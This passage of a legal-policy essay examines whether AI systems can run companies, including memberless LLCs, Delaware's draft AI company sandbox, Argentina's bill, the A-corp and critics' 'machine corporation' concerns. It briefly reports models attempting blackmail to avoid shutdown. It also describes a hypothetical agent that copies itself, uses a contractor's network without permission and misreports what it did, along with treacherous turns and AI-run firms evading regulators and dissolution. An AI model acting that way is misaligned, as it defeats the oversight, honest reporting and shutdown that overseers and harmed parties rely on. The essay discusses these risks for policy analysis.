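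The usual substitute for bankruptcy is a state receivership, in which a state judge appoints someone to run or sell the business. A receiver can keep a shop open and its license valid, which a quick liquidation would not do. But the state judge has little power over creditors in other states and can't cancel debts without the creditors' consent. When the retailer MedMen collapsed in April 2024 with liabilities of about $411 million, its Canadian parent company entered bankruptcy in Canada while a California court put its American operations into receivership.

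Cannabis companies have also been partly shut out of banking. Under Treasury guidance from 2014, a bank may serve a cannabis company if the bank keeps filing reports about the account. By the mid-2020s, about 800 of the roughly 9,000 US banks and credit unions had reported cannabis customers. Most were small, and the big card networks did not process cannabis payments, so many shops took mainly cash and had to pay for guards and armored vans. Three people died in robberies of cannabis shops in Washington State in March 2022.

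At first, cannabis companies and their lenders could not even be sure that courts would enforce their contracts. In 2012 an Arizona judge refused to make a Colorado dispensary repay $500,000 to two lenders, because the loans had financed a federal crime. The next year Colorado passed a law that stops its own courts from voiding a contract for that reason. The states that license cannabis companies thus restored much of what federal law had denied them, but no state could give them bankruptcy protection that applies nationwide.

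### Russian firms under sanctions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the property of many Russian companies. That March, the EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for payments abroad. In October it banned lawyers in the EU from advising companies established in Russia, though they may still represent those companies in court.

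Advice on Russian law remained easy to get. International law firms left Moscow, but many of their lawyers stayed and worked under new firm names. Baker McKenzie's office, for example, became Melling, Voitishkin & Partners. Russian companies had more trouble finding lawyers to advise them on English or EU law.

Payments took longer to reroute and cost more. In *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and colleagues found that the share of Russian imports priced in Chinese yuan rose from 3% in 2021 to 20% in 2022. But in late 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with Russia's war industries, and Chinese banks began to delay or return payments. Reuters reported in 2024 that some importers were paying middlemen several percent of each transfer. On Calder's $4 million sale, a 5% charge would be $200,000.

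A Russian statute of June 2020 lets a sanctioned Russian company sue in a Russian commercial court even if its contract provides for arbitration abroad. The company can also ask the court to forbid the other side from continuing a foreign case, and the court can impose a penalty of up to the whole amount in dispute if the other side disobeys. In 2021 Russia's Supreme Court ruled that the company does not have to prove that sanctions kept it from getting a fair hearing abroad.

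*UniCredit v. RusChemAlliance* shows what happens when such a statute conflicts with an ordinary arbitration clause. RusChemAlliance, half owned by the gas company Gazprom, had hired the German engineering firm Linde and a partner to build gas plants on the Baltic coast. UniCredit's German bank guaranteed the contractors' obligations in bonds that were governed by English law and required disputes to be arbitrated in Paris. After Linde stopped work because of EU sanctions, RusChemAlliance ended the contracts and demanded more than €440 million from the bank, which replied that sanctions barred it from paying.

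RusChemAlliance sued UniCredit in St. Petersburg in 2023. UniCredit asked the English courts to stop the lawsuit, and they ordered RusChemAlliance to drop it. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the English courts had the power to do this, because English law governed the agreement to arbitrate and the French courts, which supervised the arbitration, do not issue such orders.

But UniCredit had a subsidiary in Russia, and the St. Petersburg court froze about €463 million of the group's property there. It then ordered the bank to get the English order lifted or pay €250 million. UniCredit asked the Court of Appeal in London to cancel the order it had won, and the court did so in February 2025. Although the English courts had the better claim to the case under the contract, Russian courts controlled property that the bank could not afford to lose.

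The statute is much less useful against a company with no assets in Russia. In December 2024 the EU barred courts in its member states from recognizing or enforcing Russian judgments based on it. EU sanctions also prohibit payment of many claims over contracts that the sanctions have disrupted. Foreign suppliers now know that a Russian customer may escape its arbitration clause, which gives them a reason to demand payment in advance.

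Russian companies that still trade abroad have turned to arbitration centers in Hong Kong, Dubai and other places that have not joined the sanctions. Arbitrating there also subjects them to the local courts. RusChemAlliance's contract with Linde provided for arbitration in Hong Kong, and when RusChemAlliance sued Linde in St. Petersburg as well, a Hong Kong judge ordered it to stop. Even if a Russian company wins an award in Hong Kong, EU sanctions may keep it from collecting from a German debtor whose factories are all in the EU.

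### What private means can replace

Businesses can judge disputes privately at least as well as courts can if both sides have agreed on the judge. The diamond dealers' arbitrators were faster than a New York court and knew more about the trade. Private rules can also replace a state's contract law within a trade whose members know its customs. Relying on reputation may be cheaper than suing when a business makes small, repeated sales to customers who tell each other how they were treated. Software can safely hold a digital deposit.

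Private methods work poorly for large single deals, because the gain from cheating, B, is then high compared with anything the cheater can earn later. They also give little protection against whoever runs the system. Fear of losing their reputations could restrain Evolution's sellers, but not its operators, who intended to disappear anyway. Lenders who can't seize a borrower's property tend to ask for more collateral than most new businesses own.

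Bankruptcy is the hardest service to copy. The diamond club could reschedule a member's debts to other dealers, but it had no power over his mortgage lender. A cannabis company can't write a contract that binds creditors who never signed it. Entity shielding is hard to create by contract for the same reason.

Cannabis companies and Russian firms mostly filled these gaps by turning to another state rather than to private means. They relied on Colorado's legislature, a Canadian bankruptcy court, commercial judges in St. Petersburg, and arbitrators in Hong Kong backed by a local court. Each had to accept narrower reach or higher costs, but each could still appear before its new judge as a registered company with an address.

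## Whether an AI can run a company under existing law

If Calder left its sales to an AI system and the São Paulo buyer refused to pay, the system could not sue for the money. American law treats software as property, so the system cannot own the debt, and the buyer could not sue it over a faulty machine. Michalski (2018) concludes in *How to Sue a Robot* that anyone harmed by a robot also has to sue someone else. The law therefore has to attribute the software's acts to a legal person.

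### When software signs a contract

That person is normally whoever uses the software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law, two companies' programs can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware" of what they did, in the wording of the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted the model law. New York, whose law governs Calder's sale, is the exception, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers interstate and foreign trade. Under that act, a court may not reject a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind (Baker McKenzie, *Legal accountability for AI agents*, 2026).

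The federal act leaves courts to decide when that is so. One test comes from agency law, which covers acting on someone else's behalf. Suppose Calder tells its sales system never to accept less than $3.5 million, and the system agrees to $2 million. A human salesman who did this would have exceeded his actual authority. The contract would still bind Calder if its own conduct had led the buyer to reasonably believe that the salesman could set the price. Lawyers call this apparent authority. For software, a court would look at the permissions Calder gave the system and at what Calder told customers about it.

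Agency law fits AI agents imperfectly because it concerns a relationship between two persons. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and do not respond to incentives and penalties as a salesman does. They would use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as unauthorized deals and disloyalty. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) would treat some algorithms as "constructive agents", so that the company counts as having authorized or ratified what they sign.

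Calder is the contracting party on either view, but the choice could matter when the system makes a mistake. If the system is only a tool, its secret price limit is irrelevant, and Calder would have to argue that the buyer knew the price was an error. Singapore's highest court applied that test in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). In 2017, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had led two programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Since a program knows nothing in the legal sense, the majority asked what its programmer had known, and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. The court ruled that the exchange had broken its contract.

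Courts and legislatures have attributed harm in the same way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer, because the chatbot was legally separate from the airline. The tribunal disagreed, but the law firm Jones Walker notes that the ruling does not bind American courts. A 2025 California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

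All these rules look for a legal person behind the software, but that person does not have to be human.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an American LLC can give software nearly all the practical benefits of legal personhood. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) starts from members' freedom to write their own operating agreement. An agreement can already make someone's pay depend on a formula that only a computer works out. It could equally require the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.

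As long as the LLC has a member, that member can rewrite the agreement. Bayern's founder therefore transfers the program and its computers to the LLC and then withdraws. This leaves the LLC with no members and nobody inside it who can overrule the program. If Calder's founder did this with a small LLC that sells spare parts online, the LLC would own the parts and owe its suppliers. It would also own the program, which would make all its decisions.

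Such a company would still have to obey the law. Bayern accepts that regulators could restrict it, creditors could sue it and the state could dissolve it. The company would also need a way to hire a lawyer, or it would lose every lawsuit by default.

The most direct objection is that LLC statutes dissolve a company that has no members left. Under the uniform act that is the basis for more than twenty states' laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change or remove this default rule. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

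Delaware's wording supports his argument less well. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the agreement may extend the 90-day period, but the company survives only if a new member joins before the period ends. The law then treats that member as having joined when the last one left. This rule seems meant for gaps between owners, such as after a death. If an agreement extended the period to a thousand years, a Delaware judge would have to decide how literally to read the statute.

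Bayern correctly adds that a dissolved LLC keeps its legal personality while someone winds it up, which can take years. But the purpose of winding up is to pay the creditors and close the business, so the program could act through the LLC only temporarily.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer objects more broadly that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and that LLC statutes generally assume members or managers will run the company. Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC exist for a time without members. Virginia's statute and the uniform act also let people form an LLC before it has members. But founders use that rule to keep a company ready for future members, and Bayern concedes that this differs from a company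 meant never to have members.

Bayern takes Scherer's underlying point to be that judges would find the result absurd, and he asks what they would do about it. In his example, a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the LLC. Undoing the sale would be unfair if the seller got the house back and kept the money, and the neighbors have suffered no legal wrong.

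A judge could instead let the sale stand and have a receiver sell the house and pay the LLC's debts. Bayern is right that it is unclear who could ask for this. Under the Delaware statute, a member or manager may ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an LLC that can no longer carry on its business as agreed, but this LLC would have no member to ask. However, Delaware's attorney general can act against an LLC that abuses its powers, as with a corporation.

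Bayern also proposes arrangements in which the LLC formally still has members. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member, or an agreement could require 990 of 1,000 scattered members to approve any change. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, doubts that an LLC can lawfully remain without members but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reports that no court has yet granted an AI personhood. Bayern's argument does not depend on AI personhood, since the LLC is the legal person, but a court would still have to accept an LLC that no human can direct.

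### Forming a company and running one

Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports a more cautious view from Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. She told the commission in 2025 that AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate rules.

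Patibanda-Sanchez and Bayern can both be right about the first company, because Bayern's human founder files the papers before leaving. They would disagree about any later ones. An LLC is a legal person and can form another LLC, so Bayern argues that a program in control of one could obtain more. Patibanda-Sanchez's remark was an official's impression, not a ruling, and she added that her office had more questions than answers. The bill she later promoted would let an AI agent manage a company openly.

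Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the law clinic's work on whether an AI could take a more direct route, by being the managing member of a Wyoming LLC or holding a membership interest in one. But LLC statutes generally define a member as a person, so an AI would need legal personhood, which it lacks.

### Where the law still requires a human

Because Calder is a corporation, each of its directors "shall be a natural person" under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*. Nevada also requires officers to be natural persons. Calder's directors could let an AI system set prices and choose suppliers, because Delaware's statute requires only that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. But Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, and directors who never checked on the system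 could be personally liable.

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) argues that even the board is optional, because the statute lets a company's certificate provide for another form of management. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation whose certificate replaced the board with an LLC, and the state accepted the filing. The acceptance is weak evidence because the Division of Corporations only records filings, but LoPucki also relies on the statute's wording and on other scholars who read it the same way.

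*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* defends the current division between corporations and other firms. It argues that AI managers should be allowed only in private firms that are not corporations, because failures in corporations can do more damage to outsiders.

An LLC has no board, but it meets other rules that call for a human:

- Its registered agent needs someone in Delaware to accept court papers, and the LLC must give the agent the name of a natural person who can receive messages for it.
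- Under a US Treasury rule in force since 2018, a bank that opens an account for a company generally has to verify the identity of anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and of one human with significant responsibility for managing it. A memberless LLC would have no owner to name, but it would still need the manager.
- Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies were to tell the Treasury which human beings owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report.

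These rules would make it hard for a company to do business without any human involvement, but none guarantees that a human can overrule the software. The person who receives the company's mail need not have any say in its decisions. Banks look more closely, but the rule they follow is meant to identify who is behind an account, not to ensure that this person can stop an AI system.

### LoPucki's warning about a ban

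Bayern thinks legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked memberless companies, but LoPucki thinks competition for incorporation fees would stop them. Roberta Romano argues that this competition makes states responsive to companies, but LoPucki reasons that companies that can choose their regulator will choose the one that regulates least. A state that banned AI-run companies would lose fees and stop hardly any of them, because founders would register elsewhere and the internal affairs doctrine would let those companies operate in the state anyway.

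Copying makes an AI harder to shut down through bans. LoPucki imagines an AI with a company in each of ten jurisdictions, each of which has a 90% chance of adopting a ban. On average, one company would survive. If the jurisdictions decided independently, the chance that at least one company survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A human owner could also register ten companies, but a court could order that person to close them all.

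Bayern and LoPucki disagree most about how much difference a human collaborator makes. Bayern argues that software gains little from a memberless company, since it can already do almost as much with one willing collaborator who is a legal person. LoPucki answers that a human collaborator has scruples. She can also be arrested by the police or shamed by her friends and family, whereas software that controls a company alone risks only the company's money. He therefore expects such companies to do best in crime.

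LoPucki seems right that a single state's ban would achieve little, and Bayern relies on the same point when he says his plan needs only one permissive state. But LoPucki's claim that it is "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate AI control of companies seems too strong, because Congress can bind all fifty states and other countries can refuse to recognize a foreign company, as the Munich court did with an English one.

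The history of ownership reporting gives some support to both sides, because competition among states did not prevent a national rule, but the rule proved easy to undo. LoPucki thought a federal reporting law was unlikely to pass, and cited a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance. Congress passed one less than three years after his article, but the Treasury later exempted nearly all the companies it covered.

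### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho declared in 2022 that an AI system cannot be a legal person, and North Dakota and Utah did the same in 2023 and 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It listed bills in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri as pending that June, but the Washington and Missouri bills have probably lapsed because those states' regular sessions had already ended. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, which also denies personhood to animals, as a breach of the separation of powers.

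These laws mostly do not affect ordinary companies run by software. Kalantry examined the records in Idaho and Utah, contacted legislators, and found that they tied legal personhood to being biologically human. Corporations are not, so both statutes include wording that preserves their legal personhood. If Calder were an Idaho company and an AI system made all its decisions, the system would have no rights under Idaho's law but Calder would keep its own, and Bayern's LLC depends on that distinction.

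Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a company. Missouri's *HB 1746* contains the same ban. Both bills would also require owners to supervise their AI systems, and would let courts hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay for harm.

If the Ohio bill became law, an Ohio LLC could not name an AI system as its manager. The bill's effect is less clear if a human manager approved everything the system proposed, because she would hold the post and the system would have no formal role. The bill would also attribute property associated with an AI system to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, but its definition of a person includes companies. A memberless LLC could therefore argue that it was that person, and so keep the property.

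The bill was still pending in June 2026 and will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it. Even if it became law, Ohio would have trouble applying its ban on AI managers to a Delaware company, since who manages a company is an internal matter. The bill's rules on harm would be easier to apply, because a Delaware charter protects only a company's internal affairs from other states' rules, according to the State of Delaware. If the spare-parts LLC sold a defective blade that injured a worker in Cleveland, she could sue it under Ohio law whether a human or a program had approved the sale.

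## Proposed company forms for AI

Calder could let software make most of its business decisions today, but it is unclear whether a court would accept a company that no human manages. Delaware and Argentina are considering laws that would explicitly allow such companies. Three scholars have proposed a company form for groups of AI agents, and two critics want every company to keep a human who is accountable for it.

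### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

One part of the Delaware House of Representatives draft of June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The other would create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt a business from particular rules. A business would form an AIC to take part in the trial.

Suppose Calder wants an AI agent to run its spare-parts business. Calder applies to a committee whose ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice. It must describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how it would close the business, and list each rule from which it wants an exemption. The agency in charge of a rule can veto an exemption from it. Everyone in the trial remains subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and claims for damages.

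The draft's company rules would let a human own an AIC, but the trial is open only to entities formed in Delaware. A Houston engineer who wanted an AIC would first have to set up a Delaware company to own it.

The AIC's sole owner, called its member, cannot be another AIC. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, it stops being the member and the AIC dissolves. The operating agreement cannot change that rule, so a founder could not withdraw and leave the program in charge, as Bayern proposes for ordinary LLCs. But the member can be a Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner. The committee would have to spot and reject such an applicant.

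The AI agent is the AIC's manager and can sign contracts for it. Under the draft, the agent is a "person" only in that role, so it does not own the company's property. It also cannot take anyone to court, because only the member may sue in the company's name. If a customer did not pay for its blades, the agent could send reminders, but Calder would decide whether to sue. If the agent stopped working, Calder would have to run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

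Under the draft, a court would also presume that an AIC knows every fact its agent holds or can derive from its training, whereas the judges in the Singapore cryptocurrency case had to rely on what the programmer knew. The court would likewise presume that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts.

### Capital and limited liability

Calder must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", which means that it can pay its debts on time and that its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. The AIC must also hold at least that amount in cash or in securities it can sell quickly. If the minimum is $100,000 and the AIC owes its suppliers $250,000, it needs more than $350,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or such securities. It may not pay Calder a profit that would take it below those levels.

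In return, Calder does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. Someone harmed by the AIC also cannot sue Calder just because the AIC was Calder's agent or instrument, provided the AIC had adequate capital at the time.

Calder loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of the law. Under the draft, "willful" includes conduct of a kind that Calder should have known the law prohibits. Calder is also liable if it lets the AIC do business that Calder should have known was outside the purpose stated in the AIC's certificate. If the spare-parts agent began to speculate in currencies and nobody at Calder was watching, Calder might have to cover the losses.

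Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questions whether the AIC would protect owners as its supporters intend. The draft's wording leaves room for doubt. Suppose a defective blade injures a worker at a customer's factory, and a court awards her $2 million against an AIC that has $400,000 in assets and owes its suppliers $250,000. If the AIC were an ordinary LLC, she could normally collect only from its assets.

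The draft, however, requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. With the $100,000 minimum, the AIC would now need more than $2.35 million in assets, so Calder would have to pay in at least $1.95 million. Another clause protects the member from paying the company's debts, even indirectly through a contribution. A judge would have to decide which clause prevails. If the duty to add capital prevails, an owner who can afford to pay has hardly any limited liability.

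### Supervision and closure

An AIC in the trial may deal only with organizations, so Calder's could sell blades to a bakery company but not to a home baker. Before dealing with a customer, an AIC must identify its owner, give its registration number and explain its liability protections. It must also tell the customer when the trial will end, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain.

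A customer that goes ahead accepts the Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. The parties could still choose New York law to govern the contract. The draft's wording seems to rule out arbitration in London, but a federal statute that protects arbitration agreements might override it.

The agent must make a signed record of each of its actions. Calder must keep the business's records, including what the agent received and produced, for at least two years after it leaves the trial, and show them to the Secretary of State on request.

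The Secretary can suspend Calder's participation and dissolve the AIC if the Secretary has reasonable grounds to believe that Calder is about to act against the interests of Delaware or its residents. Calder could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, and the draft bars any further appeal. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital.

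Each test must finish within 24 months. The whole trial closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. If the AIC had promised a customer five years of maintenance, Calder would have to provide the remaining years itself or find someone else to do it.

The draft is not yet law. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee, and Jenkins expected it to be introduced in the General Assembly in 2027. It would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each chamber because it creates a new tax.

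### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a category of company for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). He then made the case for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, as Brakel (2026) recounts in *Should AIs be people too?*

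The name overstates how far Argentina's bill goes. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of early July, the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter (someone who sets up a company) with unlimited liability. AI systems could therefore run the business, but a human would have to represent it in law and a human, perhaps the same one, would be liable for its debts. In December, Markovic still described the new category as something Milei had proposed.

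If the promoter's liability covers all the company's debts, she is in much the same position as the hotel owner who had entity shielding without limited liability. The injured worker in the blade example could claim the unpaid part of her $2 million from the promoter without arguing about how much capital the company should have had.

That gives a wealthy promoter a strong reason to supervise the software, and perhaps a stronger one not to set up the company. But unlimited liability hardly threatens a promoter who owns almost nothing. Someone could pay such a person to sign the papers, and the worker would then recover less than she would from a company with Delaware's required capital.

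### The A-corp

Delaware's draft assumes that a company has one AI agent and that its owner can summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training in the operating agreement. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect AI systems to be much harder to tell apart than the draft assumes.

In a hypothetical set in 2030, a user lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model, a cluster of small, cheap agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and the remaining systems all report that they stayed within their instructions. It is unclear whether one AI actor was involved or dozens.

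Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify AI systems in two ways, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each act to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that caused the harm. They think penalizing humans alone will not be enough, because owners will not see much of what their agents do.

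One proposed form is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI systems run it, and its owners must be identifiable humans. Every act on its behalf must carry a digital certificate that belongs only to that A-corp. The owner gives the certificate to a managing AI, which can pass limited permissions to others, such as authority to buy steel for up to $10,000.

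An act without the certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's. A buyer would check the certificate before signing, whereas today the buyer might have to prove that Calder's conduct made the sales system look authorized. The certificate can also be traced to the human owners, which establishes thin identity.

Thick identity is supposed to come from ownership. An AI system needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would hold these through an A-corp. A managing AI that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals may lose the A-corp's resources to it, so managers have reason to choose their subordinates carefully and audit them. A-corps that do this badly will run out of money. Those that survive should behave more like single actors and take care to avoid fines, which would leave them with less for their goals.

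The certificate fits sales and loans well because they have no effect without legal recognition. The agents that used the defense contractor's network didn't need it. Investigators might still find out who paid for the computers the agents ran on, so the plan depends on AI systems getting most of their computing power through A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people would adopt the form voluntarily, and they discuss making it mandatory.

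Fines also work only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose breaking a safety rule would gain it 40, and it has a 30% chance of being caught. A fine that took everything it owned would cost it 30 on average if it owned 100, which is less than the gain, but 60 if it owned 200, which is more. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects on related grounds to giving AI systems legal personality. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, its manufacturer could tell a victim to collect from the car, which might own nothing. The A-corp's human owners would be liable only in some cases, such as when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so the plan would probably need a capital rule like Delaware's.

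Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their plan anthropomorphizes AI. They answer that their argument requires only that AI systems make decisions in pursuit of goals, not that they be conscious. As evidence that current systems have their own goals, they cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. But a model that resists shutdown in a test may still ignore a company's finances. For example, an agent told to maximize this quarter's sales has little reason to take into account a fine that arrives in three years.

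They also list "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to avoid the consequences. This is harder to prevent under their plan, because a fine deters an A-corp only while its managers expect the state to be able to collect it.

The last objection on their list is that AI systems might dominate the economy and humans might gradually lose influence. The selection process their proposal relies on could make this worse. An A-corp that reinvests everything can buy more computing power than one that pays its profits to its owners. Over time, competition might favor managers who are good at persuading their owners to take no profits. The owners' legal title would then protect them only if they could still take back the certificate and understood the business well enough to know when to do so.

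### Machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose these forms. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that letting AI systems run companies on their own would be a step towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Hoel points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that companies already have many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI in charge of a company could use those rights.

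Hoel and Aguirre call companies of this kind machine corporations. According to Markovic, one of their main objections is that nobody in such a company can go to prison. Suppose an illegal scheme earns 100 and carries a 20% chance of a fine of 400. The expected fine is 80, so a company that considers only money goes ahead. A human manager facing the same odds might also spend years in prison, and she is unlikely to risk that for her share of the expected gain of 20.

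The argument is strongest when the software breaks the law on its own initiative. A human owner who told the AI to commit fraud could still go to prison. But if she neither ordered the fraud nor had any reason to suspect it, prosecutors may have only the company to charge. They would also have to prove the company's intent using logs that could run to billions of documents. Delaware's presumptions about an agent's knowledge and intent would make this easier in civil cases, though criminal courts are wary of presuming guilt.

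Hoel and Aguirre also worry that machine corporations could be copied. In one scenario, a group of thousands of them registers in the Marshall Islands, which already recognizes organizations run partly by software, and does business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one corporation, the group files court challenges, moves that corporation's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Courts can often undo transfers made to cheat creditors, but someone has to trace and challenge each transfer. If a regulator needs a week to freeze an account and the group needs an hour to open another, the regulator will keep falling behind.

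LoPucki's ten companies in ten jurisdictions might survive because some states would not ban them, whereas the machine corporations in this scenario could survive a ban by every state as long as they moved faster than the courts.

Delaware's draft would make copying expensive. A thousand AICs would owe $1 million a year in tax, at $1,000 each, and would have to hold $100 million in cash, at the minimum of $100,000 each. Each would also have to pass through the committee. The scenario is therefore a better argument against lax registers elsewhere than against this draft. Hoel, who calls the Delaware proposal shortsighted, fears it would start a slippery slope, and later versions could drop the costly conditions.

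Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre would not let a company form or do business anywhere unless a known person has real control over it and answers for its conduct. Delaware's draft requires only a human representative whom its courts can summon, and that person need not control the agent or answer for its acts. Hoel and Aguirre would also register AI agents under a human supervisor, somewhat like cars with license plates, and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read.

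They have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human, which is also the weak point of Argentina's promoter rule. They also have not settled how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. The internal affairs doctrine would be an obstacle, as it would be for Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers, though a state could more easily defend a condition for doing business on its territory.

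### Dissolution as an off-switch

A state that charters an AI-run company can also dissolve it. Several well-known researchers and writers fear that if AI systems had rights, people could no longer justify switching off a dangerous one. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that the state's power to dissolve a corporation it created already solves this problem for AI systems with corporate rights. They think the problem needs further argument only if the law recognizes an AI system as a natural person, the legal category for human beings, because a state cannot revoke a natural person's basic rights.

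Alexander and Simon describe the power to dissolve companies as discretionary, which overstates what American states can usually do. To dissolve a company, Delaware's attorney general has to persuade a court that it abused its powers. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporate charter was a contract that a state could not rewrite at will, but states have since reserved the power to change their company laws. The AIC draft also reserves this power, and it lets the Secretary of State dissolve an AIC without going to court. Together, these provisions would bring Delaware much closer to what Alexander and Simon describe.

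Dissolving a company also does not stop its software. If Delaware dissolved Calder's AIC, the AIC would have to pay its debts and close its affairs. It would lose its bank account and the lease on its computers, and the agent would stop if it ran only there. A copy on someone else's computer would keep running. The draft addresses this separately through the applicant's sworn statement that it can terminate the agent. The state can reliably stop the agent through its power over the company only if that statement is true, or if the agent cannot get computing power without the company.

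### Who would accept the terms

All these proposals would give an AI operation the legal benefits of a company only if it stays within the state's reach. Delaware would require capital, records and an owner that its courts can summon. Argentina would require a human whose own property is at stake, and Arbel and colleagues would require human owners and assets that a court can take. Even Hoel and Aguirre would let AI systems do much of a company's work if a responsible human remained in control.

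Businesses may not want the exchange if they can get most of the same services on easier terms. An ordinary Delaware LLC costs Calder $300 a year. It requires no minimum capital, and its human manager could approve whatever an AI system recommends. An AIC costs $1,000 a year, ties up cash and can cease to exist on the Secretary's order. Its main attractions are exemptions from particular rules and a clearer legal basis for leaving decisions to software, and many businesses will need neither.

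That is a reason to apply the conditions to every company, as Hoel and Aguirre propose, instead of only to those that volunteer for a new form. They suggest that international anti-money-laundering standards could cut machine corporations off from banks. A company registered in the Marshall Islands would then have to name an accountable human to open an account in New York or Frankfurt, even if its home register did not require one.

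## Which legal services an AI operation beyond state control would lose

Rules on capital and accountable humans bind an AI operation only if it needs what the law offers in return. Suppose the agent that ran Calder's spare-parts business still buys and sells blades and holds cryptocurrency, but neither Calder nor any state can stop it. Which legal services it has lost depends on its legal position. It may act openly with no person or company behind it, or through a registered company whose human owner does not control the agent. It may also be sheltered by one state that treats it as a legal person, while other states do not.

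In the table, "settled" means that statutes, treaties or decided cases give the answer. "Inference" means that no court has decided such a case, so the answer comes from rules made for humans and ordinary companies.

| Service | No person or company | Company its owner does not control | Sheltered by one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Lost (settled) | The company has it until a state dissolves it (settled) | Kept there; other states may refuse to recognize it (inference) |
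| A known contract law | Lost, because software cannot be a party (settled) | The company has it (mostly settled) | Kept where courts accept the AI as a party (inference) |
| A neutral forum | Lost (settled for courts, inference for arbitration) | Kept if a lawyer can act on the software's instructions (inference) | The shelter's own courts, and perhaps arbitration abroad (inference) |
| Seizure of a debtor's property | Lost (settled) | The company has it (settled) | Reliable only inside the sheltering state (inference) |
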